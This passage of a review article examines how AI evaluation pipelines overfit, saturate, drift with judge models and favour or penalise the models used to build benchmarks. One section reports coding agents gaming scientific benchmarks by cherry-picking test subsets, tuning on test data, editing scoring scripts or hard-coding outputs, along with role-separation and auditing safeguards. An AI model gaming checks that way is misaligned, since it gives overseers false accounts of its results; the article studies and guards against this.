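The difference lay in the size of the available improvements relative to the noise. Most components of the evolved formulas changed the score by less than 0.005, while the selection score was uncertain by 0.007 to 0.009 either way. Increasing the validation queries from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain that survived. Patel and Patel therefore recommend building one promising candidate by hand before the search and going ahead only if its improvement exceeds a set multiple of the noise, 2.5 in their case. They had only one dataset and three main runs per condition, but the result agrees with the small losses LACE showed when selecting programs on large validation sets.

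By this standard, the ImageNet finding is weak evidence about held-out models. The ImageNet classifiers ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original test set, and the chance error on the new one was about one percentage point. A search for evaluation pipelines has perhaps three or ten held-out models, and its candidates may differ by one or two pairs. The older evidence is somewhat reassuring about held-out tasks, if there are thousands of them and the candidates differ by much more than the noise. Mania's explanation may also apply there, since an agent's successive revisions often resemble one another.

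The Kaggle evidence gives no reassurance about agents that can access the test itself, because Kaggle participants saw only the test inputs and a score. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave coding agents the original code and data of published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the results. The agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported only a favourable part of the test set or used test data to choose settings, and others changed the scoring script or wrote the final outputs into the code. Zhong and colleagues point out that this can happen without bad intent, because scientific code often lacks a fixed data split or a clearly defined metric. Limiting how often the agents could request a score would not have prevented the gaming, because they already had access to the test data and scoring code.

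### Current safeguards

Zhong and colleagues responded by separating the roles. In AGENT4SCI, their set of 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks, the agent that improves the model sees only training data and, where available, validation data. A second agent runs the submitted model on the test split, and a third checks the records for cheating. The auditing agent flagged no runs. Auditors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the earlier trial, so it is unlikely that the auditing agent simply failed to detect cheating. But they had also repaired the code, the data splits and the scoring scripts, so we can't credit the improvement to the separation alone.

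Even when the agents are separated, information can leak through the researchers. After studying where the agents fell short, Zhong and colleagues gave them extra instructions on planning and managing experiments, and Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement on the benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 20.1%. If the first test results influenced those instructions, some of the increase may be specific to these benchmarks, and only tests on new benchmarks could show whether it is.

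A stricter safeguard is to use the holdout once, after the search has ended. Shin's agent looked for a better way to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit one script, and a fixed program scored each version on data from 1999 to 2016, while the data from 2017 to 2025 stayed outside the agent's workspace. The table gives the forecast error of the final methods relative to a simple average of the forecasters, so a value below 1 means a lower error than that average.

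| Run | Search period | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs beat the simple average during the search, and two still beat it on the holdout. Run 1 kept nearly all its advantage when 2020 was excluded, so part of the shrinkage came from the pandemic rather than overfitting. The holdout is small, at 36 quarters, and none of the gains over the simple average is statistically significant at the 5% level. Shin also warns that the language model's training data may have included information about the later period. Anyone who now picks a method because it did well from 2017 to 2025 needs later data to test it, because that period has been used for selection.

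When fresh data are too scarce to set aside for a single test, statistical methods can provide part of the protection that test would give. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes SIREN, a reporting procedure published in May 2026. After the search, SIREN freezes a shortlist of finalists. It then splits the benchmark questions many times, uses one part of each split to select a finalist and the other to evaluate it, and combines the results. This estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing performs at a given tuning budget, rather than reporting the winner's own score, which the winner's curse inflates. To measure the uncertainty, SIREN uses a multiplier bootstrap, which repeatedly gives each question's contribution a random weight drawn from a normal distribution and records how much the estimate changes.

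In experiments with MMLU-Pro, the winner's score was sometimes too optimistic, and reporting it could change which system a user would deploy. SIREN's mathematical guarantee assumes a fixed shortlist and covers the choice between finalists. If an earlier search used the same questions, splitting them afterwards can't remove the overfitting already present in all the finalists. SIREN resamples questions but not models.

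The single final test is the simplest of these rules for evaluation pipelines to adopt. Shahidi and colleagues broadly followed it when they froze Benchmark Factory's benchmarks before comparing new models. The rule requires a developer to accept a bad result. If the pipeline fails and the developer repairs it, they must run the next test on models that the first test didn't include.

### Saturation is a different problem

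A test set can stay secret and still stop being useful. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that keeping the test data private did not protect against saturation. Models can get better at the task even when secrecy keeps developers from training on the answers, so this finding is not evidence that private sets leak.

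Testing a model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty can distinguish overfitting from saturation. An overfitted score falls on the new questions, while a saturated score stays high because the model has the ability being tested. Physics benchmarks show that saturation can be close even when scores aren't inflated. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked questions, reference solutions and model answers from six benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks, such as incorrect reference solutions or ambiguous questions, accounted for most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong. After the physicists corrected or removed the flawed items, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. The original scores had understated the model's ability, whereas overfitting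 overstates it, and had hidden how close the benchmarks were to saturation.

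## Pipelines calibrated on older models and applied to stronger ones

A held-out test can use only models that already exist, but developers often want a pipeline to evaluate the next frontier model, which will be more capable than any of them. Scoring that model requires extrapolating, because the pipeline's users must assume that patterns found among weaker models still hold at a level of capability where no one has checked them.

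Suppose every calibration model fails the same 300 questions of a 1,000-question benchmark. Their answers can't show which of the 300 they are close to solving, or which ones need the same skill. The next model may solve 20 of them or 250. It may also fail in new ways. A judge tuned on crude mistakes, such as programs that don't run, may accept a program that looks right but fails on one unusual input.

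### Choosing questions from known models' answers

Benchmark prediction estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cuts several popular benchmarks to about 100 questions each. One of its methods groups questions that similar sets of known models answered correctly, then keeps one question per group and weights it by the group's share of the benchmark. The method works if a new model that answers the kept question correctly also answers the rest of its group correctly.

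Their other methods use item response theory, which test designers developed for examinations such as the SAT. It gives the probability that model l answers question i correctly as

p_il = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i·θ_l + β_i))

Here θ_l is a short list of numbers for the model's abilities, α_i sets how much each ability matters for the question, and β_i sets the question's difficulty. With a single ability, α = 2 and β = 1, a model with θ = 0.5 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 12% at θ = −0.5 and 88% at θ = 1.5.

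The software first estimates α and β for every question from the known models' answers. It then runs the new model on the chosen questions, estimates its θ, and predicts its answers to the rest. With 100 questions chosen out of 14,000, more than 99% of the score comes from predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also offer a combined estimate, gp-IRT, which mixes this score with the weighted average of the model's results on the chosen questions and so depends less on the formula being right.

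On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, the best method from Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the accuracy of newly released models to within 1.9 points on average. These models were all released in less than three weeks, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a much stronger generation. The researchers also warn that patterns of correct answers can change over time, and that grouping questions by these patterns can fail for a model specialised in one field.

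In the same year, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, used the answers of more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to 739. They first dropped questions that over 95% of models answered correctly, questions on which models hardly differed, and questions almost unrelated to the total score. From the rest they chose questions by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer locates a model's ability. With one ability and the formula above, it is

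I_i(θ) = α_i² p(1 − p)

A question gives the most information about models that have an even chance of solving it, and only about a fifth as much about models that have a 95% chance. Kipnis and colleagues divided the known models' range of abilities into bands and chose the most informative question for each, so no band lay above the strongest known model. They had already removed any question that no known model could solve, because all the models had the same result on it.

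The reduced set reproduced scores on the individual benchmarks with a typical root-mean-square error of 1.5 points, and the published version, *Metabench* (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025), reports 1.24 points. The test models were held out from the fitting, but they were a random tenth of the same pool, so as a group they were no stronger than the models used for fitting.

### What happened with stronger models

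Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. They gave each method every answer from the known models but, in the main experiments, at most 50 answers from each target model. In one set-up, a random 75% of models were known and the rest were targets. In the other, the weakest half were known and the strongest 30% were targets. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times and measured the average distance between predicted and true scores.

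They included two simple methods that both use a random sample of questions. One averages the target's results on the sample and ignores the known models. The other uses the known models to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the sampled answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
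|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Among similar models, plain regression beat gp-IRT, the combined estimate from tinyBenchmarks, and searching through 10,000 samples of questions for a good one added little. On stronger models, regression had nearly three times the error of the simple average, with or without the search. Using more questions hardly reduced this error, which indicates that it was systematic rather than the result of an unlucky sample. On these models, gp-IRT did much better than regression but no longer beat the simple average.

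Part of the cause is probably that regression pulls predictions towards the average of the known models. Suppose those models average 50%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01). A score on 50 random questions has a sampling variance of about 0.25/50 = 0.005. The best linear prediction is then 0.01/0.015, or two-thirds, as far from the average as the model's observed score. This reduces noise for similar models, but for a new model with a true accuracy of 90%, the average prediction is 50 + ⅔ × 40 = 77%, which is 13 points too low.

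With 200 questions, the error in this example would fall to about 4 points, but the real regressions were still off by 11 points. The regressions fit a separate coefficient to each question, and coefficients learned from weak models may not suit strong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target was to the known models. They took the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracted the share expected by chance, and divided by the largest possible excess over chance. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For nearly every method except the simple average, less similar targets tended to have larger errors, though the correlations were often modest.

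The test is harsh in that it leaves out the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, so the jump in ability may be larger than between successive releases. The table covers only errors in scores, and a method with large errors may still rank the models correctly.

### Using the known models only for a correction

The method that held up on stronger models, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), starts from the simple average and uses the known models only to correct it. For each target, a regression on the sampled questions learns to predict the target's result on a question from the known models' results on it. If N is the number of questions in the benchmark and n the number sampled, the estimate is

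sample average + ((N − n)/N) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the sample)

Suppose a model gets 60% on a sample of 50 questions out of 1,000, and the regression predicts 55% for those questions and 50% for the rest. The sample was apparently about 5 points too easy, so the estimate is 60 − 0.95 × 5 = 55.25%. If the regression overestimates or underestimates the model's overall accuracy, the error largely cancels because it affects both predictions. The known models' results are therefore needed only to estimate which questions are relatively hard.

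AIPW beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger target models, but by less than it did with similar ones. With 50 questions, it reduced the error by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was only 2%.

A developer could use only recent, strong models as the known models, so that they are more similar to the target, but this would leave few of them. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports that choosing questions by known models' answers worked much worse with only five known models, while a method based on models' internal representations kept high ranking correlations. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* instead selects a different set of questions for each target, because targets often don't answer like the known models.

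Knowing in advance when a prediction is unreliable would also help. In *ProEval* (2026), clustering models by their results on one benchmark identified three outliers, and those three were also hard to predict on another benchmark. BenchPress, the program in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, estimates reliability partly from how much several predictors disagree. That would not reveal an error all the predictors share, and they may well share errors if they all learned from the same weaker models.

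### A fixed judge and a new version

The problem takes a second form when a team checks a judge model against trusted labels on one version of its agent, then uses the same judge to decide whether the next version is better. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested this practice on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The answers came from 35 public submissions that used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model edit code. Before collecting the main verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions to compare. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the rest changed things like the reasoning effort or the agent software.

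Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) received each issue with the proposed patch, or code change, and judged whether the patch solved the issue. A patch counted as solving the issue if it passed the project's tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through.

All three judges ranked the 35 agents much as the tests did. Kendall's correlations ran from 0.71 to 0.79, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 0.86 to 0.90 if there are no ties. But a release decision compares only two versions, and they are often close. In eight of the 60 such decisions (three judges on 20 pairs), the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. In three others, the test results showed a significant improvement that did not appear in the judge's verdicts.

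For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.0 points higher than Opus 4 on the tests, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 8.9, while the judges' estimates of the gain ranged from 10 to 16 points. In another pair, the test score fell by 0.4 points, while two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6. The test difference was positive in six of the eight declared upgrades, so the upgrades may be real, but a team relying on the judge would have been more confident in them than the test results justified.

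The evidence that the judges' errors depended on the version comes more from the size of the errors than from the number of wrong decisions. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judged difference departed significantly from what a judge with equal error rates for both versions would give. This happened about 1% of the time in Li's simulations of judges that treated all agents alike on a given task. Those simulated judges disagreed with the tests' decisions in about 33% of cases, compared with the observed 18%, so the number of wrong decisions does not prove that the errors depended on the version.

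On the same issues, judges also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same tendency in eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, though on the same 250 issues. The cause is unknown. In a randomised experiment, showing judges the agent's closing message, which could plausibly make them too trusting, had no measurable average effect.

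Some of these accepted patches may be correct, because tests sometimes reject good solutions. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample alongside the maintainers' solution, it disagreed with the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. This rate was no higher for stronger agents, so mistaken tests probably don't explain the trend. No human reviewers have checked the patches yet.

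A judge can also apply a different standard from the reference. Li had judges assess customer-service conversations from tau-bench, which scores an agent by the final state of a database. By that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on retail tasks was 9.0 points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy forbids calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which Claude did in every conversation and GPT-4o did much less often. Breaking this rule doesn't affect the database score, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. That may be a reasonable standard for customer service, but it makes the judge a poor substitute for the database score.

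### How a change in error rate reverses a comparison

Suppose two versions of an agent attempt the same 200 tasks. The judge accepts 90% of successful answers from both. It accepts 30% of the old version's failures but 50% of the new version's, because the new failures look more convincing.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 120 | 110 |
| Successes accepted | 108 | 99 |
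| Tasks failed | 80 | 90 |
| Failures accepted | 24 | 45 |
| Total accepted | 132 (66%) | 144 (72%) |

The new version is 5 points worse, but the judge's verdicts make it look 6 points better. If the judge had accepted 30% of failures from both versions, the new version's total would have been 126, or 63%. The judged difference would then have been −3 points, which is in the right direction but smaller than the true difference.

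In general, let p_old and p_new be the true success rates, and let T and F be the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts. The judged difference is

(T_old − F_old)(p_new − p_old) + (T_new − T_old)p_new + (F_new − F_old)(1 − p_new)

The first term is the true difference, reduced by the judge's inaccuracy. The other two come from the change in error rates. In the example, the terms are 0.6 × (−0.05) = −0.03, zero, and 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, for a total of 0.06. When two versions are close, the first term is small, so even a modest change in error rates can determine which one scores higher.

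### Correcting with old labels

A team with labels for the old version can estimate T and F, then correct a judged rate q by computing (q − F)/(T − F). For the old version in the example, this gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 60%, which is the true rate. For the new version, the same correction gives (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60 = 70%, but the true rate is 55%. The correction makes the comparison worse by widening the new version's apparent lead from 6 points to 10.

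This happens because the formula divides the part of the error due to changed error rates by T − F. In Li's coding experiment, the median T − F was between 0.19 and 0.38 for the three judges, so the correction multiplied that part of the error by roughly three to five. Using the old version's labels raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. Sampling noise explains part of the increase. With simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction still multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also varied by judge. In the partial data for Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

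Some teams monitor a judge by periodically having it re-mark the same human-labelled answers. This can reveal changes in the judge, but not errors caused by the answers of a new version of the evaluated model, because the set contains no answers from that version.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found a similar problem with the probabilities judges give when they are moved between subjects. Afrin and Shihab asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight fields such as mathematics, programming and summarisation. They fitted corrections to these probabilities in one field and applied them in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, answer-writing model and pair of fields. They tested whether they could use the difference in the rate of correct answers between the two fields to predict that a correction would fail.

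That difference was a weak warning that the transferred correction would fail. Its correlation with failure was 0.25 in the main experiment, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 with answers from a second model. A simple case shows why. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one field, these groups are correct 25% and 75% of the time, so the probabilities are accurate. In another, the rates are reversed, so every probability is wrong by 0.5, even though half the answers are correct overall in both fields. Unlabelled answers can't distinguish the fields either, because the judge's scores are the same in both.

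Corrections fitted on just 16 labels from the new field had a harm rate of 0.09, against 0.34 for corrections fitted on the old field. The two sets of corrections used different formulas, one with a single adjustable number and one with two, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference. The experiment supports Li's result only indirectly, because most of the judges were small models and it varied the field rather than the model version being tested.

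### The cost of labelling the current model's outputs

The natural response to both failures is to recalibrate on labelled outputs of the current model. In benchmark prediction, that means running the new model on more randomly chosen questions. With 100 questions, the simple average had an error of 3.1 points on stronger models, while AIPW, the best correction from older models, had an error of 4.0 points with 50 questions.

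For judges, Li recommends a paired audit. The team draws tasks at random, obtains the reference result for both versions on each, and uses these results to estimate the difference between the versions. The judge marks all the tasks, and the team uses its verdicts to correct for an unrepresentative sample, much as AIPW uses the known models. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is more lenient with one version, as long as the weight given to the judge does not depend on the audited sample. Li suggests auditing a minimum of about 40 tasks, because the intervals were too narrow with 20.

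The judge saves few labels. With 80 audited coding tasks, it narrowed the average 95% interval only from 14.9 to 14.2 points. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same tasks, and only the tasks on which they differ help show which is better.

Li also calculates how many tasks a team must audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, if the versions' results differ on a quarter of the tasks.

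| What the conclusion covers | Tasks without a judge | Tasks with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| A fixed set of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| Future tasks of the same kind | 778 | 613 |

These figures assume a correlation of 0.46 between judged and true differences on single tasks, the median in a set of web-browsing tasks with expert labels. The correlation for the coding judges was 0.21, and at that level the 778 tasks would fall only to about 740.

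Each task needs a reference result for both versions, so the audit of 217 tasks takes 434 results, compared with 600 for evaluating both versions on all 300 tasks. If the results come from automatic tests, they mostly take computing time, and a team may as well run the whole set. If experts have to read every answer, the audit still requires most of the reading that the judge was meant to replace. Larger differences take far fewer tasks to detect. By the same calculation, detecting a 15-point difference on future tasks would take about 80 tasks without a judge.

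## Whether automatically built benchmarks work on other models

Some construction agents have no reference ranking to reproduce. They look for tasks that chosen target models fail, because a benchmark can't show which models are better if they all score 95%. Anyone who uses such a benchmark to compare models needs to know whether its tasks are hard for models in general or mainly for the targets.

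### Difficulty aimed at one model

Suppose an agent has 1,000 candidate tasks and keeps the 400 that model A fails. Models A, B and C each solve 600 of the 1,000, and model D, which is weaker, solves 500.

| Model | Solved, all 1,000 tasks | Solved, the 400 that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A, the target | 600 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| B, a close relative of A | 600 (60%) | 48 (12%) |
| C, from another developer | 600 (60%) | 160 (40%) |
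| D, weaker | 500 (50%) | 120 (30%) |

On the finished benchmark, D ranks above both A and B. In general, if A and another model fail the same share f of the candidates and their failures have correlation c, the other model scores (1 − f)(1 − c) on the tasks that A failed. Here f is 0.4, and c is 0.8 for B and one-third for C. The selection favours a model more when its failures are less like the target's.

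Part of the penalty is bad luck, which fresh answers would remove. Suppose A has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the pool and a 30% chance in the other half. It fails 40% of the tasks on its first attempt, but solves 37.5% of those failed tasks on a second attempt. Another model with the same chances would also solve 37.5% of them, so fresh answers make the comparison fair. Any penalty that remains on fresh answers comes from weaknesses that equally capable models don't share with A.

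The problem predates construction agents. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier adversarial tests, which researchers designed to make models fail. Some altered mathematics problems by changing the numbers or having a language model rewrite them over several rounds. Others used a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect its error, to find the versions that model handled worst. Liu and colleagues warn that questions found this way can be trivial for other models, which makes rankings unstable.

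### What AutoBencher, ArenaBencher and BeTaL optimise

AutoBencher uses a language model to search for topics on which a group of existing models, rather than a single model, scores badly. Liu and colleagues adopt two of its measures. Difficulty is one minus the accuracy of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. If three models score 80%, 60% and 40%, difficulty is 0.20 and separability is (0.20 + 0 + 0.20)/3, or about 0.133.

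Only the best model affects this measure of difficulty. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, difficulty rises to 0.30, but if the weakest model falls from 40% to 30%, difficulty stays the same. A search that maximises difficulty therefore favours tasks that the current best model fails.

ArenaBencher spreads the pressure more evenly. It takes an existing benchmark and a pool of K models and updates each question as follows.

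1. A language model describes the ability that the question tests.
2. A generator writes several new versions of the question, with answers.
3. A judge model discards versions with wrong answers.
4. A random sample of about √K models attempts each remaining version, and the software averages their losses (a measure of error).
5. The versions with the highest average loss become examples for the next round of writing.

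The software also tracks how often it has sampled each model, so that no model supplies much more feedback than the others. This should reduce the penalty on any one model in the pool. But a model outside the pool still has the advantage that C had over A in the example, because its wrong answers weren't used to choose the questions.

Liu and colleagues also measure fairness, but their formula can't detect this advantage. They count the questions each model fails, divide the average distance of these counts from their mean by the number of questions, and subtract the result from one. When failing means answering wrongly, each model's failure rate is one minus its accuracy, so the average distance is the same as in the formula for separability. Fairness therefore equals one minus separability, and an update can't improve both. With scores of 80%, 60% and 40%, fairness is 86.7%, whether the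 gaps come from real differences in ability or from questions aimed at the weakest model. Liu and colleagues also define both measures on the pool that supplied the feedback, so the measures describe calibration models, not held-out ones.

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a system with a different objective. It aims to produce tasks on which one model reaches a set accuracy. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the target accuracies were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A designer model (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Grok 4) chose the settings of a program that generates tasks, such as the board size and number of moves in a spatial puzzle. The program generated a small set of tasks with computed answers, o4-mini attempted them, and the designer received the result. After ten rounds, BeTaL kept the settings that had brought o4-mini closest to the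 target accuracy.

Dsouza and colleagues then generated a larger set of tasks with those settings and tested o4-mini again. They covered all nine combinations of three kinds of task (arithmetic, spatial puzzles and airline customer service) and three designer models. The gap between o4-mini's accuracy and the required accuracy grew in eight of the nine. The average gap was 4.7 points during the search and 8.7 points on the new tasks. With GPT-5 as the designer, the gap on the airline tasks rose from 5.3 to 13.2 points. This is another example of the winner's curse, here on new tasks from the same source and with the same target model. BeTaL still came closer to the required accuracy than random search in all nine combinations.

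Dsouza and colleagues also claim that the benchmarks transfer to other models, because BeTaL did better than the alternatives when tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call this strong evidence that the tasks measure fundamental abilities instead of exploiting one model's weaknesses. The evidence is weaker than that, because they measure how far each model's accuracy is from the target set for o4-mini. They expect stronger models to find the same tasks easier, so a benchmark designed to give o4-mini 50% may be working perfectly when a stronger model scores 70%, even though the distance is 20 points. The distance would be zero if every model scored 50%, but the benchmark would then be useless for comparing them.

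A better test would compare the models' order with a trusted ranking, but two extra models are too few for that. BeTaL chooses general settings rather than individual tasks, which is one safeguard against difficulty specific to the target model. For example, longer sequences of moves probably make a puzzle harder for any model. The search could still favour a setting that o4-mini handles unusually badly, such as rotating boards.

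### AutoSciBench: two builders, two sets of tasks

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides much better data on this question, because two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each built benchmarks and were then tested on both sets. Each model wrote data-analysis tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, with data files and answers, and then tried to solve its own tasks several times. A judge model assessed whether each task had a clear answer and how often the attempts succeeded. If a task was unclear or too easy, the builder revised it, for up to ten rounds in all. The final benchmarks had about 50 tasks per field, with priority given to the hardest versions.

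Some revisions added difficulties that working scientists face. One task required counting molecules by the short DNA barcodes attached to them. At first, the answer was the number of distinct barcodes. The builder then added sequencing errors to the data, so the same molecule could appear under different barcodes. All three attempts then failed. Real sequencing data contain such errors, so other models might well find this task hard too.

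The tasks were indeed harder for models in general. Ten models averaged 79.8% on a human-made benchmark in computational biology and 57.4% on the one built by Opus 4.8. In materials science, the averages were 95.7% and 70.2%. Sol's tasks were easier, with averages of 74.1% and 77.6% in the same two fields. (The comparison in biology is rough, because many of the human-benchmark scores come from a leaderboard that used different levels of reasoning effort.)

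But the two builders did worse on their own tasks than expected from their other results. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the three fields.

| Model | Tasks built by Opus 4.8 | Tasks built by GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 | 82.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5 | 78.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8 | 94.0 | 13.2 |
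| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | 84.7 | 15.1 |
| Average of the eight models that built neither | 65.3 | 74.1 | 8.8 |

Sol led Opus 4.8 by 15.2 points on Opus 4.8's tasks but trailed it by 3.4 points on Sol's own tasks. This 18.6-point swing can't come from one model being stronger or one benchmark being easier, because either would affect both comparisons alike. The swing has a standard error of about 7 points, by a rough calculation that treats the 150 or so tasks in each benchmark as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It was 36.6 points in materials science, 15.3 in computational biology and only 4.1 in clinical imaging.

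The two benchmarks' rankings also differ more often on pairs of models that include a builder. Among the ten models, they order 8 of the 45 pairs differently: 5 of the 17 pairs that include a builder and 3 of the other 28. An evaluator could therefore use either benchmark with more confidence by leaving its builder out of the ranking.

Other models from the builders' families did not share the penalty. The other four GPT models scored 13.6 points higher on average on Sol's tasks than on Opus 4.8's, while the other four Claude models scored only 4.0 points higher on Sol's. If the penalty extended to models from the target's family, as it did to B in the example, the difference should have been smaller for the GPT models than for the Claude models. Tasks written by a model from the same family may be more familiar, though four models per family are too few to establish that.

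Kim and colleagues report that newer models scored far higher than the builders, and conclude that progress can quickly make a fixed benchmark easy. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19.5 points on Opus 4.8's tasks, and GPT-6 Astra beat Sol by 15.1 points on Sol's. Their conclusion is partly true, but the leads were much smaller on the other builder's tasks, where Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 6.6 points and Astra beat Sol by 3.3. Most of the apparent progress may therefore come from comparing a new model with one that the tasks were designed to defeat. A ceiling on scores could explain some of the drop in Opus 5's lead, since it had less room to improve on Sol's easier tasks, but not the drop in Astra's, which was smaller on the harder benchmark.

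A wrong answer key also makes a task look hard. Kim and colleagues had two models, Opus 4.8 and Sol, rate the quality of the tasks. Both gave the generated benchmarks higher average scores than the human-made ones, but these same models had written the generated tasks. In materials science, the rating for having a clear, checkable answer was 4.76 out of 5 for the human-made tasks, compared with 3.49 for Opus 4.8's and 3.93 for Sol's.

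### Benchmark Factory: acceptance checks and repairs

A search for benchmarks can avoid penalising the models it targets by not rewarding benchmarks for making those models fail. Benchmark Factory, which Meta researchers used to build coding benchmarks for five groups of developers, accepts a benchmark when the stronger of two known models passes more tasks than the weaker one. Its rules also limit how far the agent building the benchmark can tailor it to those two models.

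Besides the 5-point margin between tiers, every pass rate must be between 10% and 85%, so that no model fails or passes nearly everything. Neither check requires a person to mark individual tasks. Shahidi and colleagues chose a fixed margin because a benchmark of about 100 tasks rarely shows a statistically significant difference. The margin is only about five tasks out of 96, so it is not strong evidence by itself. They also designed a check on variation between repeated runs but didn't use it, because they ran each round only once.

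When a benchmark fails a check, the agent tries repairs in a fixed order, starting with those that give it the least power to tailor the result.

1. It rewrites the query that selects code changes, for example to ask for larger or more recent ones.
2. It changes how the prompt presents the tasks.
3. It fixes faults in the software that runs the models.
4. It inspects tasks that every model passes or every model fails. It may drop a task only because of a defect, and it must turn the reason into a general selection rule.
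5. It moves the pass mark.

The agent may not change the grader or the expected order of the models, because it could then meet the checks by changing the measurement. After five failed rounds, the case goes to a person, and a person also reviews every acceptance.

The five accepted benchmarks needed eight changes to the query, five to the pass mark, three to the software and one to a prompt. The first group also needed three changes to the grader or expected order, made while the researchers were still revising the rules. In two groups, the models were already in the right order, but the best one passed more than 85% of tasks, so the agent raised the pass mark from 60 to 75, which lowered every model's pass rate. Each round took about 480 agent runs, so one benchmark that needed four repairs took five rounds and about 2,400 runs.

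In most groups, the software also set aside 20% of the tasks as a holdout. The agent sees the holdout results in every round but may not use them to accept or repair a benchmark. This is weaker protection than hiding the results, because the agent could let them influence its repairs and nobody could easily tell. The software does check that the agent hasn't moved tasks in or out of the holdout.

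The recorded holdouts tested new tasks on the models used for calibration, so they provide no evidence about other models. They contained only 21 to 24 graded tasks, so one task changed a pass rate by more than 4 points. The top tier beat the bottom tier in every case, but the full ranking was less stable. In one group, Sonnet 4.6 tied with Opus 4.7, the supposedly stronger model.

### Results on new configurations

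The evidence comes from comparisons on the frozen benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points, and Opus 4.7 scored 6.2 points higher at high reasoning effort than at low (95% interval: 2.2 to 10.2). Shahidi and colleagues had specified in advance which side of each comparison should score higher.

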